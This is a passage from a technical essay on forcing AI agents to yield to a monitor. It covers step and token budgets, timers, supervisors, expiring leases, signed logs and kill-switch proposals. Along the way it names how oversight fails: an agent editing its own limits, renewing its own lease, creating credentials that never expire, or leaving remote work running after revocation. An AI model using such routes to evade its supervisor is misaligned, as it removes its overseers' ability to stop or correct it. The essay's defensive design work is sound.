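His argument is about proportions. The system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, has a fixed length, while the context grows. A system prompt of 2,000 tokens makes up 20% of a context of 10,000 tokens but only 1% of a context of 200,000, and its share keeps falling towards zero. Now suppose that the software adds a reminder every t tokens. If the system prompt has length p, each reminder has length r and the whole context has length L, the share of instructions is

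p/L + r/t.

Only the first term shrinks as L grows, so a 100-token reminder every 2,000 tokens keeps the share at 5% or more, however long the conversation becomes.

The arithmetic is correct, but Rivasseau's conclusion that reminders should provide "arbitrarily strong security guarantees" follows only if an instruction's influence depends on its share of the text. A model might obey a single sentence at the end of a long context, or ignore one that appears fifty times.

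Rivasseau reports no experiment and calls for tests of how often reminders should appear and how long they should be. His evidence is a reminder that Anthropic added to long conversations with Claude in September and October 2025, with instructions to stay objective and watch for signs of emotional dependence in the user. Some users complained that it kept pulling Claude back to its standard personality, and Rivasseau takes this as confirmation that reminders work. The complaints suggest that reminders can change a chatbot's tone, at least for the users who objected, but they are not evidence that a reminder would make an agent stop in the middle of a task.

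Reminders could still have helped in a case like Yue's. The harness can keep the instruction outside the conversation and insert a copy at intervals. If compaction removes the earlier copies, the agent might then run without the instruction, but only until the next reminder.

Rivasseau also wants to insert reminders into a model's reasoning. This requires software that halts the model every t tokens, adds a sentence and lets the model continue. Because the software already takes control at regular intervals, it could also keep the model waiting until a monitor responded, but in Rivasseau's scheme it gives control back immediately.

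### A high probability of stopping is not a maximum interval

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of yielding after each step, regardless of what happened before. It yields after five steps on average, but about 1.2% of its intervals (0.8²⁰) will last more than 20 steps. More generally, if the chance of yielding after each step is q, the chance of getting through N steps without yielding is (1 − q)ᴺ. Better training can raise q and make long intervals rarer, but as long as q is below 1, an interval can exceed any limit N.

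Real failures are worse than this calculation suggests, because whatever stops the agent from yielding at one step often persists to the next. If an agent yields only because of an instruction and compaction removes that instruction, the chance of yielding is lower at every later step. If it falls from 20% to 0.1%, more than a third of the affected runs will continue for another 1,000 steps, which would practically never happen at 20%.

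Anthropic's percentiles have the same limitation. A 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes means about 1,000 turns in every million last longer, but it doesn't show how much longer. The data therefore can't guarantee that every interval will be under an hour.

Even a perfectly reliable model can't yield during a long tool call, because it isn't running while the harness waits for the result.

Cooperative yielding can still complement a bound enforced outside the model. A timer cannot detect that a request is ambiguous or that a password is missing, and waiting until minute 30 to ask about either would waste the agent's time.

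## Forcing a yield with counters, timers and an outside supervisor

*Forced yielding* suspends the agent regardless of what the model decides. A designer can limit the agent's steps or tokens with a counter, limit its time with a timer, or put both under a supervisor, a separate program that starts the agent and controls its process. Most systems need a combination, because a counter alone does not limit time, and a timer needs something outside the agent to act when it expires.

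### A budget of steps or tokens

The simplest version is the counting loop from the halting argument, applied to the agent's steps instead of processor instructions. Before each model call, the harness compares the count with the limit, N. If the count has reached N, the harness saves the conversation, notifies the monitor and sends nothing more to the model until the monitor answers.

The model can't extend its budget by requesting another tool call, because the comparison ignores what the model has written.

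The step count has to include subagents. Suppose the main agent has 50 steps and starts one subagent in each. If every subagent gets a fresh budget of 50, the main agent and its subagents can take 2,550 steps in total before the monitor receives anything. A single count shared by all of them prevents this.

With a token budget, the harness has to leave room for the next response. It can cap response length and start a model call only if the remaining budget covers the cap. With a budget of 100,000 generated tokens and a cap of 8,000 per response, the agent yields as soon as fewer than 8,000 remain. The agent may leave some of the budget unused, but it never exceeds it.

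Token budgets limit time even more loosely than step budgets. If a model generates 50 tokens a second, a 60,000-token budget allows 20 minutes of generation. But a short tool call may take only 30 tokens to write, so the same budget could cover 2,000 such calls. If each of those ran for two minutes, the agent would go 67 hours without yielding.

### Counters in programming languages

Programming languages have used such counters for decades. Haynes and Friedman introduced the *engine* in 1984 and developed the idea in *An Abstraction of Timed Preemption* (1985). An engine wraps a computation so that it runs only while it has fuel. As Dybvig and Hieb explain in *Engines from Continuations* (1988), whoever runs an engine supplies two procedures and some fuel, measured in ticks. If the computation finishes early, one procedure receives the result and the number of ticks left. If the ticks run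 out, the other receives a new engine that contains the rest of the computation.

The new engine does nothing until someone gives it more ticks, so it is like an agent that has yielded. The program that holds it can run it, keep it for later or discard it. Dybvig and Hieb use this to write a small operating system in about a page of code. The system keeps a queue of engines and runs each in turn for a random number of ticks between 1 and 100. Engines that haven't finished go to the back of the queue.

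A tick need not stand for a fixed amount of work, but Haynes and Friedman required any looping computation to consume ticks, since otherwise a program could run forever on a single tick. Dybvig and Hieb meet this requirement by counting procedure calls, because all repetition in Scheme, the language they use, goes through procedure calls. They also point out that if the system adds the counting by rewriting the programmer's code, calls inside separately compiled library code aren't counted. Similarly, an agent's step budget doesn't count the work done inside a long tool call.

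The programming language Erlang, which Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, shares a computer among many small processes by counting each one's *reductions*, which are roughly function calls. Erlang swaps a process out after 4,000 reductions, according to a line of its source code reproduced in slides from the programming conference Lambda Days. (Slides from QCon London (2019) give 2,000, but the source code is better evidence.) The process returns to a queue and later continues from where it stopped, so even an endless loop can't keep the other processes from running.

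This works only for code written in Erlang. The QCon slides describe the system as preemptive at the Erlang level but cooperative at the C level, so a function written in C keeps the processor until it returns. In the mailing-list thread *NIF appropriateness*, Sverker, an Erlang developer at Ericsson, says the normal time slice is about one millisecond and suggests splitting long C functions into smaller pieces. A C function can call the runtime, the program that executes Erlang code, to check whether its slice is over, but it still has to return on its own.

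Even in ordinary code, a reduction doesn't correspond well to a fixed amount of time, as a contributor to *Interesting benchmark performance*, another thread on the Erlang list, noted. A process may still have many reductions left after running a slow built-in function.

Erlang programmers can also move a slow function elsewhere. According to a reply in the forum thread *Dirty NIF question*, C functions marked as "dirty" run on their own scheduler, where they don't hold up ordinary processes. Similarly, an agent's harness can start a six-hour calculation as a separate job and let the agent check on it now and then. Each of the agent's steps then stays short, but the job keeps running when the agent yields unless the supervisor pauses it too.

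WebAssembly is an instruction format that lets a host program run code it doesn't trust. Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly, has a counter that is also called fuel, and most instructions use up one unit. According to Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution*, the host can terminate the program for good when the fuel runs out, or it can make the program yield by pausing it and taking back control. If the program yields, the host can decide later whether to resume it.

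Fuel is deterministic, so a program given the same fuel stops at the same place every time unless something else changes its behavior. This makes runs easier to reproduce. A step budget rarely does the same for an agent, because the model may respond differently to the same prompt and the websites it visits change.

### A timer that suspends the process

Wasmtime's alternative to fuel is based on time. The host keeps a number, the *epoch*, which it increases at intervals, perhaps once a second, and gives each program a deadline, such as one epoch from now. The program compares the epoch with its deadline at the start of every function and each time a loop repeats, according to the developer cfallin, who proposed the mechanism in *Add epoch-based interruption for coop...* (2022). In the proposal, cfallin describes this as cooperative, but the program's author can't leave the checks out because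 Wasmtime inserts them when it compiles the code.

Epoch checks slow programs down by about 10%, less than fuel does, but the same program may stop at a different place each time it runs. The mechanism also relies on the host, because the program never reaches its deadline if the host never increases the epoch.

For an agent, the operating system can do the suspending. On Linux, one process can send another the signal SIGSTOP, which the receiving process cannot catch or ignore. A second signal, SIGCONT, later lets it continue from the same instruction. A supervisor can use these signals as follows:

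1. When control returns to the agent, the supervisor reads the clock and sets a deadline T seconds later.
2. It waits, whatever the agent is doing.
3. At the deadline, it sends SIGSTOP to the harness and to every process that the harness has started.
4. It checks that they have all stopped, saves their state and notifies the monitor.

The supervisor should time the interval with a monotonic clock, which only moves forward. If it used the ordinary system clock, anyone who set that clock back an hour would lengthen the interval by an hour.

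Suspending the harness during a model call usually does no harm. The model may finish its response on the provider's server, but no tool call in the response can run while the harness is suspended. If the connection closes in the meantime, the harness can resend the request when it resumes, because in a design like Codex each request contains the whole conversation.

Some operations cannot stop immediately. A Linux process waiting for a disk may not respond to the signal until the disk operation finishes. A designer may also choose to let a database finish writing a record, because a partial record could be worse than none. The worst-case delay has to include the time these operations take.

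### The longest possible interval

A limit of N steps bounds time only if every step has a maximum duration, S. The interval also includes the transfer time, H, which is how long it takes to suspend the agent, save its state and give the monitor control:

longest interval with a counter = N × S + H

Now suppose a timer goes off after T seconds, and U is the longest operation that the supervisor cannot interrupt. In the worst case, such an operation starts just before the timer goes off and runs to its end:

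longest interval with a timer = T + U + H

The timer can suspend the agent in the middle of a step, so the length of a step doesn't matter here. But if the harness checks the clock only between steps, no step can be interrupted, so U equals S.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Each step has at most 80 seconds of generation and 120 seconds of tool time. The longest uninterruptible operation takes 120 seconds, and the transfer takes 5 seconds.

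| Mechanism | Calculation | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counter of 50 steps | 50 × (80 + 120) + 5 = 10,005 s | about 2 h 47 min |
| 15-minute timer, checked between steps | 900 + 200 + 5 = 1,105 s | 18 min 25 s |
| 15-minute timer that can suspend mid-step | 900 + 120 + 5 = 1,025 s | 17 min 5 s |

The fifty steps can take up to 10,000 seconds, which is almost all of the counter's total. If a typical step lasts 12 seconds, the agent will usually yield after about 10 minutes, far sooner than this worst case.

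The 15-minute timer doesn't give a 15-minute bound either. To get one, the designer has to set the timer to 900 − 120 − 5 = 775 seconds, or 12 minutes 55 seconds. Alternatively, the harness can refuse to start an uninterruptible operation unless there is time to finish it. If the agent requests a two-minute database write in minute 14, the harness holds the write until after the yield. The longest interval is then T + H, or 15 minutes 5 seconds. An uninterruptible 20-minute operation will never fit within a 15-minute bound, so the designer has to split it up or do without it.

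Adding the 50-step counter to the timer that can suspend the agent mid-step leaves the longest interval at 17 minutes 5 seconds and limits each monitor review to 50 steps.

The formulas are only as reliable as the numbers that go into them. Saving a conversation may take a second, but copying a large database could take an hour, and the longest delay seen in testing may not be the longest possible. A supervisor can help by imposing some time limits itself.

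### A supervisor that owns the process

A supervisor starts the agent as a separate process and keeps the power to suspend, resume or kill it. A basic supervisor could run this loop:

```
prepare the agent, suspended
repeat:
    steps = 0
    deadline = now + T
    resume the agent
    wait until the agent finishes, asks to yield,
        completes N steps, or now >= deadline
    suspend the agent and every process it started
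    if any of them is still running after U seconds:
        kill it
    save the conversation, the files and the log
    decision = wait for the monitor
    if decision is "redirect": add the monitor's instruction
    if decision is "roll back": restore an earlier saved state
    if decision is "stop": kill the agent and exit
```

If the monitor lets the agent continue, the loop repeats. If the supervisor had to kill the agent, the supervisor first restarts it from the saved state. The wait for the monitor has no time limit, so the agent stays suspended if no answer arrives. Engineers call this *failing closed*, which means that the system blocks further action when a component fails or an answer is missing.

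Killing whatever is still running after U seconds makes U a limit instead of an estimate, but it may leave an operation half finished. But a Linux process stuck waiting for a disk may not respond even to a kill signal. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the supervisor can pause or switch off the whole machine from outside.

The supervisor also needs a reliable count of steps, which it can get by forwarding every model request itself. If only the supervisor has the model provider's API key, the harness cannot make a call that the supervisor doesn't count.

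Some recent research agents already have parts of this design. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reproduces published machine-learning results and then tries to improve on them. It reports improvements on 105 papers, at an average of about five hours per paper. The system's AgentMonitor component runs outside the main loop and reads a live stream of the main agent's messages, tool calls and results. If the agent keeps trying to install the same broken package, for example, AgentMonitor can tell it to try another approach.

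AgentMonitor also tracks the remaining clock time and limits the number of rounds. It terminates a run that passes its time limit, and if a run stops responding, it cleans up the whole group of processes. The time limit ends the run instead of making the agent yield, but the system has some of what a yield would need. It keeps its notes in files outside the model's context, and it saves a version of the code before each change so it can restore that version if the change fails.

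AutoSOTA's scheduler assigns papers to processors. Whenever a task starts or finishes, the scheduler writes the state of the work to disk, including each task's process ID and start time. After a crash, it can restart, check which processes are still running and carry on. Tasks run independently of the scheduler, so they continue even if it exits.

Letting an agent keep running after its supervisor crashes suits unattended research, but if the supervisor enforces a yield bound, the agent has to stop when the supervisor does. Otherwise, if the supervisor crashes in minute 3, nothing will suspend the agent in minute 15. The saved start time lets a restarted supervisor work out that a deadline has passed, but it doesn't help while the supervisor is down. To make the agent stop, either a second program can watch the supervisor, or the agent can depend on permissions that expire unless renewed.

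Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, give their monitor more control over the agent. The monitor launches the agent and owns its terminal, so it can send instructions and continue or stop the run. When the agent reaches a decision point, a second language model reviews a summary of the evidence and advises the monitor. The agent can write a final report, but the run isn't finished until the monitor's loop records it as finished. If the work is incomplete, the monitor reopens the run with a new instruction. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that a prompt can't do this because it can't start another turn once the agent has stopped.

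In Srinivasan and Paragiri's clearest case, the agent was improving a model that predicts how much land wildfires burn. It produced two versions with almost identical overall scores, 0.6774 and 0.6767. The version with the higher overall score reduced the score for boreal forest by 0.086, while the other reduced it by only 0.004. With the monitor in place, the run accepted the version with the lower overall score. This is a single run, as they acknowledge, and it doesn't show how often such a monitor would change the outcome.

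Their monitor waits until an evaluation has finished and its result files are complete, so the reviewing model has finished work to judge. But waiting for completion doesn't limit how long the agent can run before yielding. They describe no limit on clock time, and without one, an evaluation that never finished could postpone the review forever. A supervisor could review finished work when it is ready and suspend the agent at the deadline if it isn't.

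### Keeping the mechanism out of the agent's reach

None of these mechanisms guarantees a yield if the agent can change them. An agent with a shell tool can usually edit any file that its user account can edit. If the harness runs under the same account, N may be a number in one of those files. The agent could change it without intending to escape supervision. For example, if asked to fix a program that keeps timing out, it might raise the wrong limit.

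Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, list four properties that a control must have if it is not to depend on the agent's cooperation. Both work at ARYA Labs, which developed the kernel, a gate that approves or refuses each consequential action. The kernel does not make an agent yield at intervals, but the same properties suit a program that does:

| Property | In the kernel | In a yield supervisor |
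|---|---|---|
| Process separation | The kernel runs in its own process, and the agent cannot change its code, settings or stored data. | The agent cannot change the count, the deadline or the supervisor. |
| Enforcement on the only path | Every consequential action must pass through the kernel before it takes effect. | The agent has no way to call the model or use tools without the supervisor. |
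| Failing closed | If the kernel gives no valid answer, the action does not happen. If the kernel is missing, the agent does not start. | If the supervisor or monitor is unavailable, the agent stays suspended. |
| Signed evidence | Outsiders can check a log of allowed actions, signed with a key that the kernel does not hold. | Outsiders can check when each interval began and ended. |

This design differs from tools such as Galileo Agent Control and the Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit in requiring a single path. According to Dobrin and Chmiel, those tools run inside the agent's process and act only when the agent's software calls them. Checks inside the process can, however, examine every step, including those that never reach the outside world. Dobrin and Chmiel suggest combining the two, with these tools supplying detailed rules and the kernel enforcing them.

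The signed log makes a bad decision detectable, though it does not prevent one. If somebody took over the kernel and made it approve everything, an outsider could compare the approvals with the rules and find the ones that broke them. A yield supervisor's log would similarly let an auditor check whether every interval stayed within the bound.

Dobrin and Chmiel summarise their failure rule as "no kernel, no agent". The agent refuses to start if it cannot reach the kernel. If it loses contact later, it must stop taking consequential actions after a short tolerance period. The same rule would solve the problem of a crashed supervisor, although the tolerance period would add to the worst-case interval. However, a kernel outage also stops the agent's work, and anyone who can overload the kernel can cause an outage.

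They also offer machine-checked proofs that the system fails closed. The first uses Z3, a program that proves logical statements, on a simplified model of the gate. It shows that when the system is set to fail closed, the gate lets a request through only if the kernel has answered "allow" and no communication error has occurred.

The second proof covers the actual code and uses Kani, a tool that can check a function in the programming language Rust for every possible input. The function checked here is part of a *circuit breaker*, which blocks requests after repeated failures and later lets one through as a test. Its inputs are which of three states the breaker is in, whether the waiting period is over, and whether a test request is already under way. Kani confirms that the function permits a request only when it should.

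That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible inputs, and Dobrin and Chmiel also include a test that tries all twelve. The proof is complete for this function, but the function is tiny. Separate code reads the clock and passes the function a value indicating whether the waiting period is over, and the proof assumes that value is correct. For a yield bound, this clock-reading code would be among the most important to verify. Dobrin and Chmiel say they have tested, but not proved, the code that handles signatures, the log and the rules.

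They then tested the kernel on a working system that can modify itself, using an adversary built to escape its controls. Of 1,000 attempted modifications, 704 targeted the parts critical to safety, and the kernel blocked them all. It allowed the other 296, which were harmless. With the kill switch on, it blocked another 300 modifications, including 91 harmless ones. In a separate set of 6,240 authorisation requests, they found no successful bypass.

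The experiment used a deterministic world model, a program that represents an environment and predicts how it will change, rather than a language-model agent. The results therefore don't show how the kernel would perform with an agent that writes its own shell commands and reads untrusted web pages. Dobrin and Chmiel chose the kinds of attack themselves and have not yet commissioned an outside team to look for others. They also did not confirm that the changes the kernel authorised persisted, so the experiment tests the kernel's decisions more than their effects.

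The experiment also relied on the untested assumption that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the program that stores the kernel's rules. A yield supervisor relies on a similar assumption about its own account and settings, which its designer would have to check separately for every tool the agent can use.

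## Permissions that expire unless the monitor renews them

If a supervisor crashes or loses its connection to the agent, the agent carries on past its deadline. A *lease* reverses this default. It gives the agent permission to act for a limited time, and the permission ends unless the monitor renews it, so the monitor can stop the agent by doing nothing.

A gate can enforce the lease by refusing any new external action after expiry. The agent's process may still be running, and the model may still be reasoning, but if the lease also covers access to the model, the agent can't take another step. A full yield also requires saving the agent's state and showing it to the monitor.

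### How a lease works

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the mechanism for a problem that has nothing to do with AI. A workstation keeps copies of files so that it doesn't have to fetch them from a server every time, but a copy goes out of date if somebody changes the original. The lease is the server's promise not to let a file change without the workstation's approval. It works as follows:

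1. **Grant.** The server sends the file together with a lease of, say, 10 seconds.
2. **Use.** Five seconds later, the workstation can open its copy again without contacting the server.
3. **Renewal.** Once the 10 seconds are over, the workstation has to ask the server to extend the lease before it uses the copy again. If the file has changed, it receives the new version.
4. **Expiry.** When somebody wants to change the file, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. If it can't reach one of them, it waits until that lease runs out and then makes the change.

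Expiry is the useful part for controlling an agent, because the workstation's permission ends at a known time even if it and the server can't communicate. Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the Andrew file system, in which permission lasted until the server sent a message withdrawing it. If the message couldn't get through, the server allowed the file to be changed anyway, and the workstation might go on using the old version. To limit this problem, Andrew workstations checked with the server every ten minutes.

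For files that many workstations share and that rarely change, such as standard commands, Gray and Cheriton suggest that the server broadcast lease renewals at regular intervals. When such a file is about to change, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the existing leases to expire. A monitor can stop an agent in the same way.

Short leases require more renewals, but the overhead falls quickly as the term grows. If a workstation reads files R times a second and a lease is usable for t seconds, one request to the server covers 1 + Rt reads on average. Gray and Cheriton measured R at 0.864 in their system. A 10-second lease therefore covers about 9.6 reads, which cuts the checking traffic to roughly 10% of what it would be if the workstation asked before every read. Total traffic at the server was only 4.5% higher than with permissions that never expire. For an agent,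 the overhead depends mostly on what the monitor does before it renews, since a program can check a log in a second but a person may need half an hour.

In Gray and Cheriton's design, the workstation checks its own lease and stops using the file when the lease ends. The design handles crashes and lost messages, but it excludes machines that behave arbitrarily. An agent might ignore an expired lease, so the check has to happen in a gate that the agent can't change.

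### Short-lived credentials

Many computer systems already use short-lived credentials, which are a form of lease. Each credential is a signed token with an expiry time, and the agent's software sends the token with every request. The receiving service checks the signature and expiry time, and usually doesn't need to contact the issuer.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) requires every permission to expire. When an agent passes a permission to another agent, the copy can't outlast the original. An agent with a long task needs a controller to renew its permissions at intervals and record each renewal. The system discards all expired permissions before it decides on any action. Each permission has its own expiry time, so an agent could lose the ability to send e-mail while it can still read files.

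Expiry limits how long the agent can act without the monitor only if renewal requires the monitor. Many login systems also issue a longer-lived token that software can automatically exchange for new credentials. An agent with such a token can renew its own lease and keep acting while the monitor is offline. An agent might also use a valid credential to create something that outlasts the credential, such as a new account or a password with no expiry date. The gate has to refuse such requests, or give whatever the agent creates the same expiry time as the lease.

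### A ten-minute lease

Suppose leases last 10 minutes, and the monitor renews one at 10:00:00 and then fails. The gate keeps accepting actions until 10:10:00, so the agent can act unmonitored for 10 minutes.

An agent's actions can continue after its lease expires. Suppose the monitor renews a 10-minute lease at 10:00:00. If the gate accepts a 2-minute action at 10:09:59, one second before expiry, the action ends at 10:11:59, which is 11 minutes 59 seconds after the renewal. In general, if the lease lasts L and the longest action lasts A, the agent's actions can continue for almost L + A after the last renewal.

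As with a timer, a designer who needs every action to end within 10 minutes can shorten the lease to 8 minutes or have the gate refuse 2-minute actions after 10:08:00.

The gate should also replace the old expiry time at each renewal instead of adding to it. If the monitor renewed a 10-minute lease once a minute and the gate added 10 minutes to the remaining time, the agent would have 91 minutes of authority left after nine renewals.

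A renewal can also arrive late. If the monitor sends it at 10:00 and then fails, but the network delivers it at 10:04, a gate that counts from delivery will accept actions until 10:14. To prevent this, the gate can request each renewal, include a fresh random number in the request, and count the 10 minutes from when it sent the request. It accepts only a signed reply that contains that number, which also stops anyone from recording an old renewal and resending it.

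### Whose clock decides

In this arrangement, the gate times the lease with its own clock. If it used the agent's clock, the agent might be able to set that clock back, and even without tampering, the agent could overrun the lease if the clock ran slow.

Gray and Cheriton identify two dangerous clock errors when the server and the leaseholder use separate clocks. If the leaseholder's clock runs slow, it keeps using the lease after it has expired on the server. If the server's clock runs fast, the lease expires there too soon, while the leaseholder is still using it. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals.

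Their remedy is to make the holder stop early. If the server grants a term tₛ, the holder can use

t = max(0, tₛ − d − ε),

where d is the time the lease takes to reach the holder and ε is an allowance for disagreement between the clocks. With a 10-second term, a delay of 0.1 seconds and an allowance of 0.5 seconds, the holder can use the lease for 9.4 seconds.

A gate that measures the whole interval itself doesn't need its clock synchronized with any other, but the clock must run at nearly the right speed. If it is 1% slow, a 10-minute lease lasts about 10 minutes 6 seconds.

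With signed credentials, however, the issuer usually writes the expiry as a time of day, and each service compares that time with its own clock. If a service's clock is 5 seconds behind the issuer's, the service will accept requests until 10:10:05 by the issuer's clock. The 2-minute action can then end 12 minutes 4 seconds after the renewal.

A gate that restarts without its records should treat every lease as expired. After a crash, however, the file server has to assume that a workstation may still be relying on a lease, so it waits for the longest term it might have granted before it allows any changes.

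### Heartbeats, watchdogs and train drivers

Engineers use several other mechanisms in which silence triggers a response. They differ in who has to send the signal.

| Mechanism | Who must signal | What silence triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | The supervised program, by sending a short message at regular intervals | The supervisor assumes that the program has failed and usually restarts or replaces it |
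| Watchdog timer | The software on a device, by resetting a counter before it reaches zero | The hardware restarts the device |
| Vigilance device | The train driver, by responding to a light or sound | The train gives a warning and then applies its brakes |
| Lease on an agent's permissions | The monitor, by renewing the lease | The gate refuses the agent's actions |

Heartbeats and watchdog timers detect software that has frozen. They are much less useful against an agent that is busy doing the wrong thing, because an agent deleting the wrong files can still send its heartbeat on time. When heartbeats do stop, the usual response is a restart, which sets the agent going again.

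The vigilance device is closer to a lease because the signal comes from the driver, who controls the train. The train stops if the driver fails to send it.

Railways also learned that the signal must be hard to give by accident. An older device, the dead-man's pedal, applies the brakes when the driver's foot comes off it. In 2003 a train derailed at Waterfall, near Sydney, after its driver had a heart attack. The official inquiry found that the weight of his legs could have kept the pedal in position. A vigilance device repeatedly requires a new response, which an unconscious driver can't give, although a tired driver may start responding out of habit.

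A script that renews an agent's lease every few minutes will keep doing so after the reviewer has gone home. The renewal program could instead require the reviewer's decision on the most recent part of the agent's log before each renewal. The reviewer might still approve without reading it, but somebody would have to be there.

### When the monitor does not answer

A designer has to choose what happens when the monitor is silent. The agent can stop, continue, or move to a safe state.

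Stopping is the natural default for a lease, and the only one of the three that preserves the strict rule that the agent can't act until the monitor returns control. With continuing, the agent no longer needs the monitor's approval and goes ahead unless the monitor objects within a time limit. That may be acceptable for an agent that is only reading published papers, but it also lets an agent keep working when the monitor has crashed and can't object.

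The difference can depend on a single, easily missed parameter. Tallam defines six ways for a governance system to intervene in an agent's work. One of them, *pause*, suspends the agent until a condition becomes true, and the designer can add a timeout. When the timeout elapses, the agent resumes where it left off even if the condition never became true, and the definition doesn't require another check first.

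In Tallam's example, an agent is about to make a high-impact tool call, and the system pauses the agent while re-examining its authority. The pause comes just before the call leaves the system, which Tallam describes as the last chance to prevent an action without having to undo it. If the timeout is five minutes and the re-examination takes six, then under the definition as written the call goes ahead before the re-examination finishes.

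A pause with a timeout guarantees only a delay, not a yield, because the agent can act again without the monitor's permission when the timeout expires. Removing the timeout solves this, and Tallam treats an indefinite pause as equivalent to a refusal.

Two of the other interventions handle a missing response differently. *Escalate* sends the decision to a person or another authority, and the agent resumes only when an answer comes. *Defer* waits for a condition until a deadline, after which the system reconsiders the case. It often then pauses or escalates, so the outcome may again depend on whether the pause has a timeout.

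Elsewhere, the architecture fails closed if a component can't enforce a decision before the action. A designer could easily assume the same rule covers a pause that nobody answers. Tallam tested a partial implementation, but none of the reported tests covers a pause that times out.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping isn't always safe. If an agent controls a data centre's cooling, the machines may overheat if its lease expires on a hot afternoon and the valves stay where they are. An agent switching a hospital's records to a backup server could leave doctors with neither copy if it stops halfway. Similarly, some German trains let the driver override a passenger's emergency brake so that a burning train doesn't stop in a tunnel.

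In such cases the designer needs a *safe state* and a way to reach it without the monitor. Many drones, for example, fly back to their starting point or land if they lose contact with the operator. In the data centre, the gate could give control of the valves to an ordinary thermostat when the agent's lease expires. The thermostat would probably waste energy, but it can keep the machines from overheating until somebody returns.

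Sometimes only the agent can finish the job safely. Because Tallam's permissions expire separately, a designer could set permission to start new database transfers to expire after 10 minutes and permission to complete or cancel existing ones to expire after 15, leaving the agent 5 minutes to tidy up. Those 5 minutes count towards the time it can act unsupervised. The gate must also define the closing actions narrowly, because a vague permission to "restore normal service" would let the agent do almost anything.

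A safe state also takes work to design, and the right one can change during a task. Before the hospital's agent starts the switch, the safe choice is to leave the old server running. Near the end, the safe choice may be to complete the switch. I think a designer who can't specify the safe state at each stage shouldn't give the agent that task without a person standing by.

### Expiry dates for whole AI systems

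A lease on permissions leaves the AI system itself able to run. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, suggest applying expiry to the system as a whole. Their broader plan is to build hardware that runs only software carrying a mathematical proof that it meets certain requirements. The hardware checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it. They describe three versions of expiry or limited supply on such hardware:

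- **Mortal AI.** The software has a built-in expiry date, and the hardware, which contains a trusted clock, will not run it after that date.
- **Throttled AI.** The chips need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep working, an idea that Tegmark and Omohundro credit to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its chips.
- **A kill switch.** The tokens expire soon after they are issued, so whoever issues them can shut down every system that depends on them by halting the supply. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to bacteria that scientists have bred to need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape from the laboratory.

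Mortal AI has a fixed lifetime and no renewal, so it limits the system's total running time but doesn't give a monitor regular chances to decide whether the system continues. Throttling limits how much the system can compute by rationing tokens, but unused tokens could become a reserve. If one token runs one chip for an hour, a project that has saved 1,000 tokens can run 100 chips for 10 hours after the supply stops. Only expiring tokens work like a lease, because they soon become useless if saved.

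How long a permission lasts also has to suit its purpose. A chip licence that the owner renews every 30 days might help a government enforce a rule about who may use the chip. It would do little for someone supervising an agent, who might have to wait a month for the agent to stop.

Tegmark and Omohundro present all three as research problems that they invite readers to work on, and they acknowledge that some components of their overall plan did not yet exist. The chip would need a clock and a licence check that its owner couldn't alter, even in a laboratory. They propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's cryptographic keys, and they want proof that these sensors would detect every physically possible attack. This requirement is far stricter than what a gate on a company's own server has to meet.

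### Whoever controls renewal can halt the service

The main objection to leases is that they give a great deal of power to whoever renews them. A company that depends on an agent would lose it whenever the renewal service failed. A government that licensed chips could switch off a foreign hospital's AI during a dispute, and a criminal who gained control of the service could demand a ransom. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge part of this problem, warning that small groups with too much power become targets for persuasion, bribery and blackmail, and that hardware which disables itself can let attackers deny people its use.

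The objection is more serious when a lease gives someone control they didn't already have. A company that runs an agent on its own computers can already switch it off, so a lease gives the company no new power over it. But if a chip buyer needs renewals from the seller's government, that government gains the power to switch off a chip it has already let the buyer have.

The monitor can renew permissions well before they expire. If it renews a 10-minute lease every 2 minutes, at least 8 minutes remain whenever the monitor fails, so most short outages don't interrupt the agent's work. A longer lease allows for longer outages, but it also lets a misbehaving agent keep its permissions for longer.

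Another reply is to divide the power among n renewal authorities and have the gate require approval from any k of them. It then takes n − k + 1 refusals to halt the agent and k approvals to keep it running. If two of three authorities must approve, no single one can halt the agent or keep it running. Outages also halt the agent less often. If each authority is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, at least two of the three are unavailable at once only about 0.03% of the time. But if all three use the same cloud provider, one outage could still stop the agent.

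The choice of k, the number of authorities that must approve a renewal, is a compromise. With five authorities and k = 5, any one of them can halt the agent by refusing. With k = 1, all five would have to refuse to halt it, so one careless or corrupt authority could keep a dangerous agent running.

Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to write the conditions for each action into secure hardware, along with rules for changing them, such as a voting procedure. An official then couldn't refuse a renewal on a whim if the conditions were met. But this moves much of the power to the people who write the rules, and a monitor sometimes has to refuse for a reason the rules don't cover.

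These replies can make the power to halt the service harder to abuse, and a good safe state reduces the harm when somebody does abuse it. They cannot remove that power, because a lease is a control only if somebody can refuse to renew it.

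## Making a pause stop actions already under way

Suspending an agent or letting its lease expire prevents it from starting anything new, but doesn't stop actions it has already started. In the earlier database example, the copying script kept running after the agent yielded.

### Work that outlasts a pause

A model can request several tool calls in one response, and many systems run them in parallel. If one call stops to wait for approval, the others may carry on. Programs also tend to hand slow tools to a *worker thread*, a separate line of execution within the same process. When the task is cancelled, the program often just stops waiting for the thread, which then finishes its work unobserved.

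A supervisor that suspends the whole process also freezes its threads, but it can't freeze anything outside the machine. A cloud service, for example, will run a job scheduled for 2 a.m. even if the agent that set it up is no longer running.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a controller can wrongly conclude that everything has stopped. An agent puts a message in a remote queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's access token, and sees the agent's process exit. Each observation is correct, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a completed transaction. Revoking the token doesn't prevent this because the queue has already accepted the message.

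### What "stop" means in six frameworks

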